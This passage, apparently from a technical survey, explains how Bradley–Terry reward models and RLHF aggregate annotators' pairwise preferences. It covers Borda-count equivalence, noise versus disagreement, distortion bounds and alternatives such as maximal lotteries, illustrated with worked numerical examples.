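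Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues wrote the problem as a system of polynomials. They used algebra software to check one numerical case and found only the true solution and the same solution with the types' labels swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result to all cases except a set of measure zero, so scores and shares drawn from a continuous distribution have probability zero of being an exception. Each further item adds equations that are linear in its two scores.

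The exceptions matter even though they have measure zero, because they include types with opposite tastes. Suppose 60% of annotators have one set of scores and 40% have the same scores with the signs reversed. The 40% cancel out an equal number of the majority, so the pooled rates are the same as if 20% of people had the majority's scores and 80% had no preference about anything. If the majority puts A two points above B, both populations choose A 58% of the time, and their rates match on every other pair too.

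Real groups are unlikely to be exact opposites, but some may come close, for instance if one likes long, detailed answers and the other likes short, plain ones. The two explanations then predict nearly the same rates, and separating them could take a very large dataset. Zhang and colleagues assume the rates are known exactly, and leave open how much data one would need and what happens with more than two types.

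Their result also depends on each type following Bradley–Terry. In the example above, the 74% could come from identical people who choose A over B 69% of the time, B over C 69% of the time and A over C 74% of the time. No Bradley–Terry scores produce those rates, but real people may not follow the model. The misfit shows that a single Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but the analyst can attribute it to disagreement only by assuming that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model.

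### Choosing among three responses

Another approach is to change the question. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) models annotators as judging responses by a weighted sum of features such as relevance and style. The weights, β, differ between people, and each choice also has a Gumbel error. The aim is to recover the distribution of β across the population.

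One pairwise comparison per person is not enough to separate error from disagreement. If half the population has weights β and half has −β, every comparison splits 50/50, whatever β is. Asking people to pick their favourite of three responses can reveal preferences that these comparisons hide. Suppose the first group gives the three responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the second gives them −2, 0 and 2. Then 44% of people choose the first response, 12% the second and 44% the third, whereas people with no preference would choose each a third of the time.

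Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which says that one choice among three or more options per person can determine the whole distribution of β, given unlimited people. It requires that

- extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it,
- the features of the responses vary continuously over a range that includes zero, and
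- people's weights are unrelated to the responses they see.

A similar result holds for types in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that with two types and at least four items, single choices from menus of two, three and four items together determine the mixture.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities. Two of the personalities were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of users. Every user made one choice, from either two or three phrases, and an algorithm then sorted the users into groups and trained a language model for each group. With two phrases, the best model for each of the opposed groups matched that group's preferences 51.5% and 55.0% of the time. With three phrases, both figures rose to 58.4%, while the third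 group's figure fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plenty of data with the true group labels reached between 71% and 77%, so adding a third phrase provided only part of the benefit of having the labels.

A similar result holds when utilities follow a normal distribution, as in Thurstone's work. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) allows the utilities of different items to be correlated, so someone who likes one joking answer may tend to like another. Each pairwise rate then depends on the average difference between the two items' utilities and on the spread of that difference, and each pair has its own spread. Because there are as many spreads as rates, the rates don't contain enough information to determine the averages. With three or more items, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit the same comparisons.

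Adding choices among three answers resolves this. Suppose people split 50/50 on every pair drawn from answers a, b and c. If a and b are almost the same and c is quite different, people will choose c about half the time when offered all three. If the utilities of the three answers are independent and equally spread, they will choose c a third of the time.

Linking each voter's answers is an alternative to larger menus. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) also describes each voter by a set of weights. One comparison per voter is enough to find the average weights, and two are enough to find the full distribution of weights across voters. Finding one person's weights takes far more, because, as Chidambaram and colleagues point out, the number of varied comparisons from that person must grow with the number of features, which is very large for a realistic reward model.

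### How much the noise model decides

The theorem about choices among three is compatible with Fishburn's example, where choices from every menu were not enough to tell two populations apart, because the theorem relies on the items' features. Chang and colleagues prove that a model with varying weights and Gumbel errors can approximate any distribution over rankings of a fixed set of items if it has enough features, usually at least one fewer than the number of items. With three features, it can therefore approximate both of Fishburn's populations as closely as one likes, and they make the same choices. To separate the populations, the analyst needs other items with different features and has to assume that people apply the same weights to those items.

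With fewer features, the model rules out some populations whatever the data. Chang and colleagues examined a dataset of four fishing sites described only by price and quality. A model linear in those two features could not produce half of the 24 possible rankings, and some of its best predictions were still off by more than 70 percentage points. Such a model could give a unique answer about who prefers what while leaving out many of the people concerned.

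The Gumbel error matters even more for telling noise from disagreement. Suppose the people with fixed utilities s + g choose among three items, and s is a weighted sum of features. The third item only adds another waiting time to the race, so their first choices follow the same formula as those of identical people who make Gumbel errors. An analyst who applied the theorem would conclude that everyone has the same weights and that the remaining variation is noise, even though all of it comes from lasting differences in taste.

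Correlated normal utilities have the same ambiguity. The correlations could describe people with different, stable tastes, or one person whose taste for jokes varies over time. A reward model that learns a spread of scores for each response also has this problem, because the spread could come from either source. Choices among three responses can reveal more about the distribution of utilities, but finding out whether a utility is stable takes a second answer from the same person.

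## What the single fitted score denotes

A Bradley–Terry fit gives every item a score even when anonymous comparisons can't show why people's choices vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, these scores rank the items by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an item to each of the others.

The name comes from a voting method that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival the voter ranks lower. Dividing a candidate's points by the maximum possible gives the chance that a random voter prefers that candidate to a random rival.

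### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem is that item A gets a higher fitted score than item B exactly when A has a higher Borda count. It assumes:

- **Unlimited data.** The observed choice rates equal the rates in the population.
- **Uniform pairs.** Every pair of items is equally likely to come up for comparison.
- **An unrestricted score function.** The fit can give each item any score, whatever it gives to similar items.
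- **Regularisation.** The fit adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss.

The penalty ensures that a best fit exists. If everyone prefers A to every other item, the unpenalized loss keeps falling as A's score rises, so no finite score minimizes it. The theorem also holds without the penalty when a finite best fit exists.

None of these assumptions concerns why choices vary. The Borda count depends only on the pooled choice rates, so noise and disagreement that produce the same rates produce the same scores.

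Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, had already connected Bradley–Terry fits with Borda counts. They studied when ranking methods converge to an optimal ranking as the data grow. A version of the Borda count and the Bradley–Terry fit both do so under a condition they called "low noise", which requires that if one item beats another head to head, it also wins more often overall. Data can meet this condition even if no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce them. Siththaranjan and colleagues extended the connection to comparisons with hidden context, such as the annotator's identity.

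### Proof

Let p_ij be the share of comparisons between items i and j that favour i. The pair adds

−p_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) − (1 − p_ij) log σ(r_j − r_i)

to the loss. As in the earlier example with one pair, the slope of this expression with respect to r_i is the predicted rate minus the observed rate, σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij. At the best fit without a penalty, the slopes for item i add up to zero over all the other items, so

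Σ σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ p_ij, with both sums over every j other than i.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for item i if it is compared once with every other item. The right side is the average number it actually wins. The fitted model must match each item's total, even if its predictions for individual pairs are all wrong.

It remains to show that items with more wins have higher scores. Define

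G(t) = Σ σ(t − r_j), this time with the sum over every item.

G(t) is the predicted number of wins for a hypothetical item with score t that is compared once with every item in the set. At t = r_i, the sum includes a comparison of item i with itself, which adds σ(0) = ½, so G(r_i) equals item i's observed wins plus ½. Because G is the same function for every item and increases with t, items with higher scores have more wins. Dividing an item's wins by its number of rivals gives its Borda count, so the fitted scores and the Borda counts rank the items in the same order.

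With the penalty, the first equation gains a term λr_i on the left (after rescaling λ), and G gains a term λt. G still rises with t, so the argument is the same.

The first step depends on the logistic curve. With Thurstone's normal curve, each slope has an extra factor that varies with the size of the gap, so predicted and observed totals need not match. The second step needs a curve that never goes flat. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) considers a more flexible curve that can have flat stretches, where two items with different scores may have the same predicted wins. It recommends ranking by predicted wins instead of score.

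### Five annotators

Suppose three annotators rank A first, B second and C third, and two rank B first, C second and A third. Borda's method gives A 6 points, B 7 and C 2, out of a possible 10. The Borda counts are therefore 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. (Siththaranjan and colleagues include each item's comparison with itself, which counts as half a win. This changes the numbers to 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30 but can't change the order.)

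With C at 0, the unregularised fit gives A a score of about 1.24 and B about 1.55. It makes these predictions:

| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first item | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are off by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel in each item's total. A's predicted wins add up to 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.2, the same as its observed total of 0.6 + 0.6.

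The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of annotators choose A, because B does better against C. If A and B were tied at 1.39, the model would predict that each beats C 80% of the time. A's 60% win rate against B is higher than the predicted 50%, which pulls A's score up. But A beats C only 60% of the time, which pulls its score down twice as strongly, while B beats C every time, which pulls B's score up.

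Voting theorists call A the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Borda's method can fail to choose such an option if a large minority puts it last. People disagree about whether that is a fault. B is nobody's last choice, which may be a good reason to prefer it for an assistant that gives everyone the same answer, but the three annotators who prefer A may reasonably object that they are the majority.

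They could also change the result by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of Borda's method. If they claimed to rank C above B, the Borda counts would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win.

In RLHF, a weak penalty can again turn a small lead into a large one. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the ideal trained model favours B by 58 to 42 when the penalty weight β is 1 and by about 21 to 1 when β is 0.1.

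Five identical people who each gave the first ranking 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time would produce exactly the same scores, but there would be no majority for the fit to override.

### An average of percentiles

The Borda count can also be calculated one person at a time. A's percentile for a person is the share of the other items that the person ranks below A, and A's Borda count is the average of that percentile over everyone. In the example, three people rank A above everything else and two rank it below everything else, so the average is 3/5, or 0.6. For B, it is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.7.

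Siththaranjan and colleagues write this as

Borda count of a = E_z[F_z(u(a, z))].

Here z is the hidden context, such as who is judging and on what occasion, and u(a, z) is the utility of item a in that context. F_z converts a utility into a percentile among all the items, with ties counting as half. The identity holds because the Borda count averages over both people and rival items. Averaging over the rival items first gives the item's percentile for each person.

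Average utility is E_z[u(a, z)], the same expression without F_z. The difference between them is therefore what happens to strong preferences when F_z turns them into percentiles. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three items, here called X, Y and Z:

| Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
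| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

The fit puts Y first, even though X has by far the highest average and a majority prefers X to each of the others. In the largest group, X leads Y by 7 points, which is one place in the ranking. In the second group, Y leads X by only 3 points, but that is two places because Z comes between them. These two groups cancel out exactly (60% × 1 place against 30% × 2), so the last group, which favors Y, puts Y ahead.

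With many items, the compression is greatest at the extremes. If a person's utilities follow a normal distribution, moving an item from the average to one standard deviation above raises its percentile from 50 to 84, but moving it from two standard deviations above to three raises it only from 97.7 to 99.9. An answer that someone finds dangerous may therefore score only slightly lower than one they find merely poor.

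Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this compression can hide a minority's strong need, but also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Another advantage of percentiles is that they do not require a common unit of utility. If one person's utilities were all a hundred times larger, that person's percentiles would be the same. An average of utilities needs some way to decide how one person's 10 compares with another's.

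### When the ranking matches average utility

The fit ranks items by average utility if people's deviations from the average are similar enough across items. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for the case where the differences between each item's utility in a particular context and its average utility are independent from item to item and all follow the same distribution. They add a mild requirement, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy, that an item with even a slightly higher average than another wins more than half of their comparisons.

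Suppose A has a higher average than B. Because their deviations have the same distribution, A beats any third item at least as often as B does, and it beats B more than half the time. A therefore has more wins in total, and by the Borda theorem it gets a higher score.

Pure error may meet this condition. If an annotator misjudges each answer by a random amount, and the errors are about the same size for every answer and unrelated from one answer to the next, then the deviations are independent and identically distributed. With normal errors, this is Thurstone's Case V with no correlation.

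But some answers are harder to judge than others. In Thurstone's earlier example, specimens B and C have the same value, but C has three times the dispersion. B beats A 92% of the time, C beats A only 74% of the time, and B and C each beat the other half the time, so the Borda counts of B and C are 0.71 and 0.62. B would still rank above C if C's value were slightly higher than B's, even if all the variation came from one person's errors. A long technical answer could likewise score too low relative to a short one that people find easy to assess.

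Lasting disagreement usually breaks the condition because people have reasons for their tastes. Someone who likes detail will tend to value every detailed answer above its average utility, so their deviations on those answers are not independent. Some items also divide people more than others. In the example with X, Y and Z, the deviations are +4 or −6 for X and +0.2 or −1.8 for Y, while Z has none.

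The fit can still rank items correctly by their average utility. It does so for the people with fixed Gumbel tastes in the previous section, whose deviations are independent and identically distributed, even though none of the variation is error. A ranking that matches average utility therefore doesn't show that people agree. The condition on the deviations also concerns utilities that nobody observes. Anonymous comparisons can't in general reveal the ranking by average utility, however many there are.

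### The closest Bradley–Terry approximation

The Borda theorem describes the order of the scores, while Pukdee and colleagues describe the whole fit, without assuming that every pair is equally common. They start from the probability that people choose one response over another for a given prompt. The data determine this probability for every pair that appears in them, even if no scores underlie the choices.

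*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) notes that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the pairwise probabilities for three items only if the chance of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A in separate comparisons equals the chance of all three results going the other way. For the five annotators, the first chance is 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the second is zero because nobody chooses C over B.

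When the probabilities don't fit together, the model settles for the closest approximation. Pukdee and colleagues measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If people choose A with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence between a pair's choice rate p and the model's prediction q is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. The Bradley–Terry loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair was compared. Minimising the loss therefore finds the scores whose predictions are closest, on average, to the choice rates in the dataset, which statisticians call a projection.

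For the five annotators, with equal weights, the average divergence at the best fit is 0.111. Among scores that don't put B above A, the best are those that tie them, with an average divergence of 0.116. The fit therefore reverses the majority's choice between A and B for a small gain in overall accuracy. If annotators had compared A with B more than twice as often as either of the other pairs, the fit would have put A first.

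Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on artificial data with 16 items. They started with choice probabilities that followed Bradley–Terry, then altered them so that no set of scores could reproduce them exactly, while keeping the closest Bradley–Terry approximation the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached that approximation in both cases. The typical error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered data, where more comparisons could not make the closest approximation itself fit any better.

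The choice probabilities could also support a different ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that one could train a model to predict each pair's outcome without scoring individual items, then choose a voting rule separately. Copeland's rule, for instance, ranks items by how many others they beat in a majority vote, and it would put A first in the five-annotator example.

Scoring rules give fixed points for each place in a voter's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda's rule, which has equal steps between places, is the only one that can be calculated from pooled pairs. The two populations with opposite rankings in the previous section show why. Every pair split evenly in both populations, so Borda's rule gives a three-way tie in each. Counting only first choices gives a tie between a and c in one population and between b and c in the other, so its result can't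 be calculated from the pairs alone.

### Deployed reward models

Real reward models depart from the theorem's assumptions in several ways, and some departures matter more than others.

Limited data is the easiest to deal with. If every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the proof also applies to the sample, and the fit ranks items by their wins in it. The ranking is then only as reliable as the win totals. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses Arena, a website that asks users to vote between answers from two anonymous AI models and ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores. When researchers submitted identical copies of a model there, one copy ranked several places above another, although the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlapped.

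A bigger problem is that the Borda result can fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. Each item's predicted wins still match its observed wins, with each pair weighted by its frequency, but the function G now has different weights for different items, so more wins no longer guarantee a higher score. Similarly, in sport, a team that loses most of its matches in the top division may be better than one that wins most of its matches in the second.

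For example, suppose four answers have true scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They compare only the first answer with the second, the first with the fourth, and the third with the fourth. The second answer wins only 27% of its comparisons, while the third wins 73%. A Bradley–Terry fit still puts the second above the third, because it uses the chain of comparisons that connects them. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that the definition of the Borda count becomes ambiguous when some pairs are missing.

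Shirali and colleagues show that a version of the theorem holds without uniform pairs if both responses to a prompt come independently from the same distribution, as when a developer samples two answers from one language model. Each pair's frequency is then the product of its two responses' frequencies, so an item's own frequency cancels out of its equation and the same function G remains for every item. The ranking follows a Borda count that weights each opponent by its frequency, so it can depend on how the developer sampled the responses. This version assumes unlimited data and no penalty on the scores.

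Shirali and colleagues prove the result for DPO, where the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before training follows the Borda count. The trained model may therefore still produce a response with a low Borda count more often than one with a high count, if the first was much more likely before training.

The result doesn't cover datasets in which the two responses are related. Developers may pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, or create a better answer by editing a worse one. Pukdee and colleagues say the Bradley–Terry model itself may be a poor fit for edited pairs in particular.

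The assumption of an unrestricted score function is the hardest to defend. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, each conversation comes with two final responses. With only two items, the Borda count is the share of people who prefer each one, and if one person judged the pair, that share is a single vote. A function that could give every response any score would memorise these votes. Reward models are useful because they can't treat each response separately, so what they learn from one prompt affects their scores on others.

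Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, such as length and politeness. Because all responses share the same weights, the predictions at the best fit must match the average difference in each feature between chosen and rejected responses, but they no longer have to match each response's number of wins. If length were the only feature and B's length fell between A's and C's, no weight could put B first, whatever its Borda count. A large neural network is far more flexible, but it isn't guaranteed to be flexible enough to match those win counts.

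Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores closely matched the Borda counts in a simple simulation. The items were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an item's utility equaled its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. An item's average utility therefore always equaled its number, and the item at 1 had the highest average. But its Borda count was only 0.55, the same as that of the item at 0.45, because half the time it lost to everything below 0.8. This test was much closer to the theorem's assumptions than a language model's training data would be, because a single number described each item and the pairs came from the whole range.

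In real datasets, the choice of training pairs can affect how accurate a reward model is on new responses. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on general-purpose instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. They also measured connectivity, which is low when two score functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still differ widely on the test responses. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety, had low connectivity and were right 74% and 75% of the time. The model trained on SHP had the highest connectivity and was right 78% of the time, and the one trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

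For a deployed reward model, the projection is therefore the safer description. Training pushes the scores towards the closest match the network can represent to the pooled choice rates on the pairs that annotators saw. To measure how closely the scores agree with a Borda count, researchers would need many responses to the same prompt and enough annotators on each pair to estimate the choice rates, but a dataset like HH-RLHF has only two responses per prompt.

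## Where the fitted score departs from the average preference

Suppose 80% of an assistant's users prefer answers that omit a piece of information, and 20% prefer answers that include it. Omission is worth 1 unit of utility to each person in the majority, and inclusion is worth 10 units to each person in the minority. Inclusion then has the higher average utility, by

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

If 80% of people prefer omission to inclusion and everyone answers consistently, 80% of comparisons favour omission, and its Bradley–Terry score is higher than inclusion's by log 4, or about 1.39. The gap would be the same if inclusion were worth 1,000 units to each person in the minority.

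Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical case of this kind. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less often. This spares most customers a small inconvenience, but low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

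### Why more comparisons don't reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Their proof needs only two options, A and B. A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so any method must rank the options the same way for both and will be wrong for one of them.

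Each person in this proof always makes the same choice when shown the same pair. If their choices varied, they would contain some information about preference strength, because in the Bradley–Terry model people choose less consistently when their preferences are weaker. But Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even with two items and two annotators who both follow the model, any method's estimate of their average scores can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. The populations below all choose A 70% of the time, as in the running example.

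| Population | Average gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 0.85 |
| Half choose A 99.9% of the time, half 40.1% | 3.25 |
| 80% choose A 87.5% of the time, 20% have a gap of −10 and almost never do | −0.44 |

Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to any number of items and any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with utility. In one proof, they concentrate a preference in fewer people while keeping the average the same. If everyone in a population puts A 1.2 above B, 77% of choices favour A. If instead 1% of people have a gap of 120 and everyone else is indifferent, the average gap is still 1.2, but only 50.5% of choices favour A. With one person in 10,000 and a gap of 12,000, the figure is 50.005%. As the preference becomes more concentrated, the choices approach fair coin tosses, so no fixed number of comparisons is enough for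 every population with the same average.

This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' earlier result about identifying two types of people, because they assumed the analyst knows the choice rates exactly. In a diluted population, the number of comparisons needed to measure those rates well enough grows without limit.

### The effect of which responses annotators see

A response's Borda count depends on the other responses in the dataset, but its average utility does not. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of annotator, who follow the Bradley–Terry model and value three responses as follows:

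| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B beats A in 50.2% of comparisons, but A beats C in 57% and B beats C in only 52%. When A and B are equally common among the sampled responses, B gets the higher fitted score if C makes up 2% of the sample, and A does if C makes up 4%. The order reverses without any change in people's preferences, even with unlimited data.

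The amount of within-person noise can also reverse the order of A and B. When all three responses are equally common, A ranks first. If annotators become noisier, so that each difference in utility counts half as much in the Bradley–Terry formula, B moves above A even though the averages haven't changed.

Adding a new response can also reverse the order of A and B. B leads when the dataset contains only A and B. If the developer then adds a response that is worth 2 to both types and is nobody's favourite, A moves ahead because it beats the new response 86% of the time, while B beats it only 63% of the time. This violates the principle that voting theorists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

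The extra responses may be near-copies of existing ones, since language models often produce several answers that differ by only a few words. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding near-copies can substantially change the scores from a standard fit. They propose a weighted fit in which a response counts for less if the dataset contains others like it, and prove that near-copies then have little effect. Their guarantee requires a measure of similarity between responses and annotators who value similar responses similarly.

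Shirali and colleagues also describe a case in which the winner is a response that nobody strongly favours. Three equally common types of reader compare summaries:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average preference but the highest Borda count. It wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, because readers who weakly prefer it often choose the other summary. If every reader always chose the summary they preferred, it would win two thirds of them. Shirali and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between average and Borda count "mediocrity promotion", although the medium summary is also the only one that no type of reader ranks last.

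They analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to see whether such reversals could occur with real opinions. They estimated how highly different groups of respondents valued each answer option, then calculated Borda rankings with the options sampled at different frequencies. Sampling some options more often than others could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

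One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". When the options were sampled equally often, the third had the highest Borda count, although Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning each ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely", the first preference of Republicans, had the highest average score. Shifting 20% of the sampling probability was enough to change the Borda winner.

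The survey respondents did not compare pairs of options, so these results depend on the model that converted their answers into scores. The 20% counts questions for which some sampling scheme could cause a reversal. It doesn't measure how often the sampling in actual training data causes one.

### What annotators can gain by misreporting

Under Borda count, a win against one rival improves a response's standing against all the others. An annotator who prefers A to B and B to C can therefore help A against B by choosing C over B, as the majority could in the earlier five-annotator example. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators for reward models have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

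Annotators can also exaggerate without reversing a preference. Someone who slightly prefers A might honestly choose it 60% of the time, but choosing it every time would make the preference look strong. The minority in the Pell Grant example could not counter this by exaggerating too, because they already choose inclusion whenever they can.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer has a separate report from each person. Under one such rule, people vote on every choice the system will face. Another, called *random dictatorship*, follows the preferences of one person picked at random.

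Voting prevents exaggeration by counting only which option each person prefers, not how strongly. With a simple majority vote, the assistant would therefore still leave out the grant information. A random dictatorship would include it 20% of the time, matching the minority's share, however much they needed it.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

Even if no rule can always find the response with the highest average utility, we can measure how far short a rule might fall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best achievable average utility.

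In this model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses x over y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). The constant k is the same for everyone, and a larger k means less noise. The model covers one prompt at a time and allows unlimited comparisons.

Noise helps in this setting. In the opening example, suppose people waver so much that someone with a preference worth 1 unit follows it only 61% of the time, while someone with a preference worth 10 units follows it 99% of the time. The share of choices for omission is then

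0.8 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.49,

so the pooled score narrowly favours inclusion. The majority's wavering cancels out much of its advantage in numbers.

But even with noise, choice rates only partly reflect how strong preferences are. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, yet it moves the choice rate only about four times as far from 50% (49 percentage points against 11). The logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger, so choice rates underweight strong preferences.

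Gölz and colleagues use this flattening to prove a limit on how well any rule can perform. They imagine a minority that values one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at some small amount. If that amount is 0.1, k is 4.6 and the minority is 19% of the population, every comparison splits 50/50. No rule can then identify the special response from the comparisons, although its average utility is 2.3 times that of any other.

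With many responses and one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

If people choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues consider that limit quite reasonable for a worst case. As k grows, the limit rises without bound, because perfectly consistent choices show which response a person prefers but not how strongly.

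Borda count does not achieve this limit. Its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 when k is 4.6. For large k, its distortion is at least about twice the best possible. These figures apply when the developer is free to choose any response. In RLHF, the trained model must stay near its starting point, and the guarantee can worsen exponentially as k grows.

One example has three responses, a, b and c. Most people love c, mildly like a and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority loves only b. Annotators nearly always see a or b paired with c, and b wins slightly more of these comparisons than a does because the minority reliably chooses it over c. The fit therefore gives b a higher score than a. If the starting model almost never produces c, and training can't make c much more likely, the choice is effectively between a and b. Training then favours b, although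 nearly everyone prefers a.

This case depends on a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. They show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if the sampling of one response in a pair depends on the other.

### Maximal lotteries

*Maximal lotteries*, a rule the economist Peter Fishburn studied in 1984, does reach the limit. It gives each response a probability of being chosen, so that no other set of probabilities would win against this set more than half the time. If one response beats every other head to head, the rule always chooses it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, the rule chooses each a third of the time.

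Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. It trains a model whose answers people prefer, on average, at least half the time to those of any other model equally close to the starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the limit, regardless of how the developer samples pairs or how tightly training restricts the model.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for this rule with an example structured like the five-annotator one, where maximal lotteries would choose A instead of B.

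With only two responses, however, maximal lotteries follow the majority. If annotators are consistent, the rule selects the response that omits the Pell Grant information, as Borda count does. Its guarantee covers the worst case and does not ensure a higher average than Borda count in every population.

A developer who knows something about each user can also give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves that a single model can meet the same limit on distortion for many overlapping groups. The result requires only one comparison per person, but the developer must choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, both in training and in use. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the model can always give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1.

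One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93% of the utility that the best fixed choice would have given it, compared with 78% under Nash learning.

### The dispute over the target

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training loss functions as implicit voting rules and suggests using the axioms of voting theory to specify and audit them. Whether departing from the average counts as an error depends on which axioms one accepts. The table shows what three rules choose in the examples so far, with consistent annotators in the first two rows and Bradley–Terry noise in the others.

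| Example | Average utility | Borda count | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | Include | Omit | Omit |
| X, Y and Z (previous section) | X | Y | X |
| A, B and C, equally common | B | A | B |
| Summary length | Short or long | Medium | Medium |

Supporters of average utility can appeal to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that society's preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, as Wojtowicz and colleagues explain. The theorem does not determine the weights, but equal weights are a natural starting point.

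Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the limits of comparison data. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities leaves the comparisons unchanged, but it can change who is worst off, and so which response is best for the worst-off person. They prove that, under mild conditions, the only way to combine people's utilities for a response without this problem is a weighted sum plus a constant. The theorem does not apply to Borda count, which also uses people's utilities for other responses.

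A developer who wants to maximise average utility may not need to know its exact size. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that if utilities are weighted sums of features, the developer only needs to know the average weights up to a common scale. Doubling the weights has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For other kinds of utility, knowing the correct order of the responses is generally not enough unless there is no penalty.

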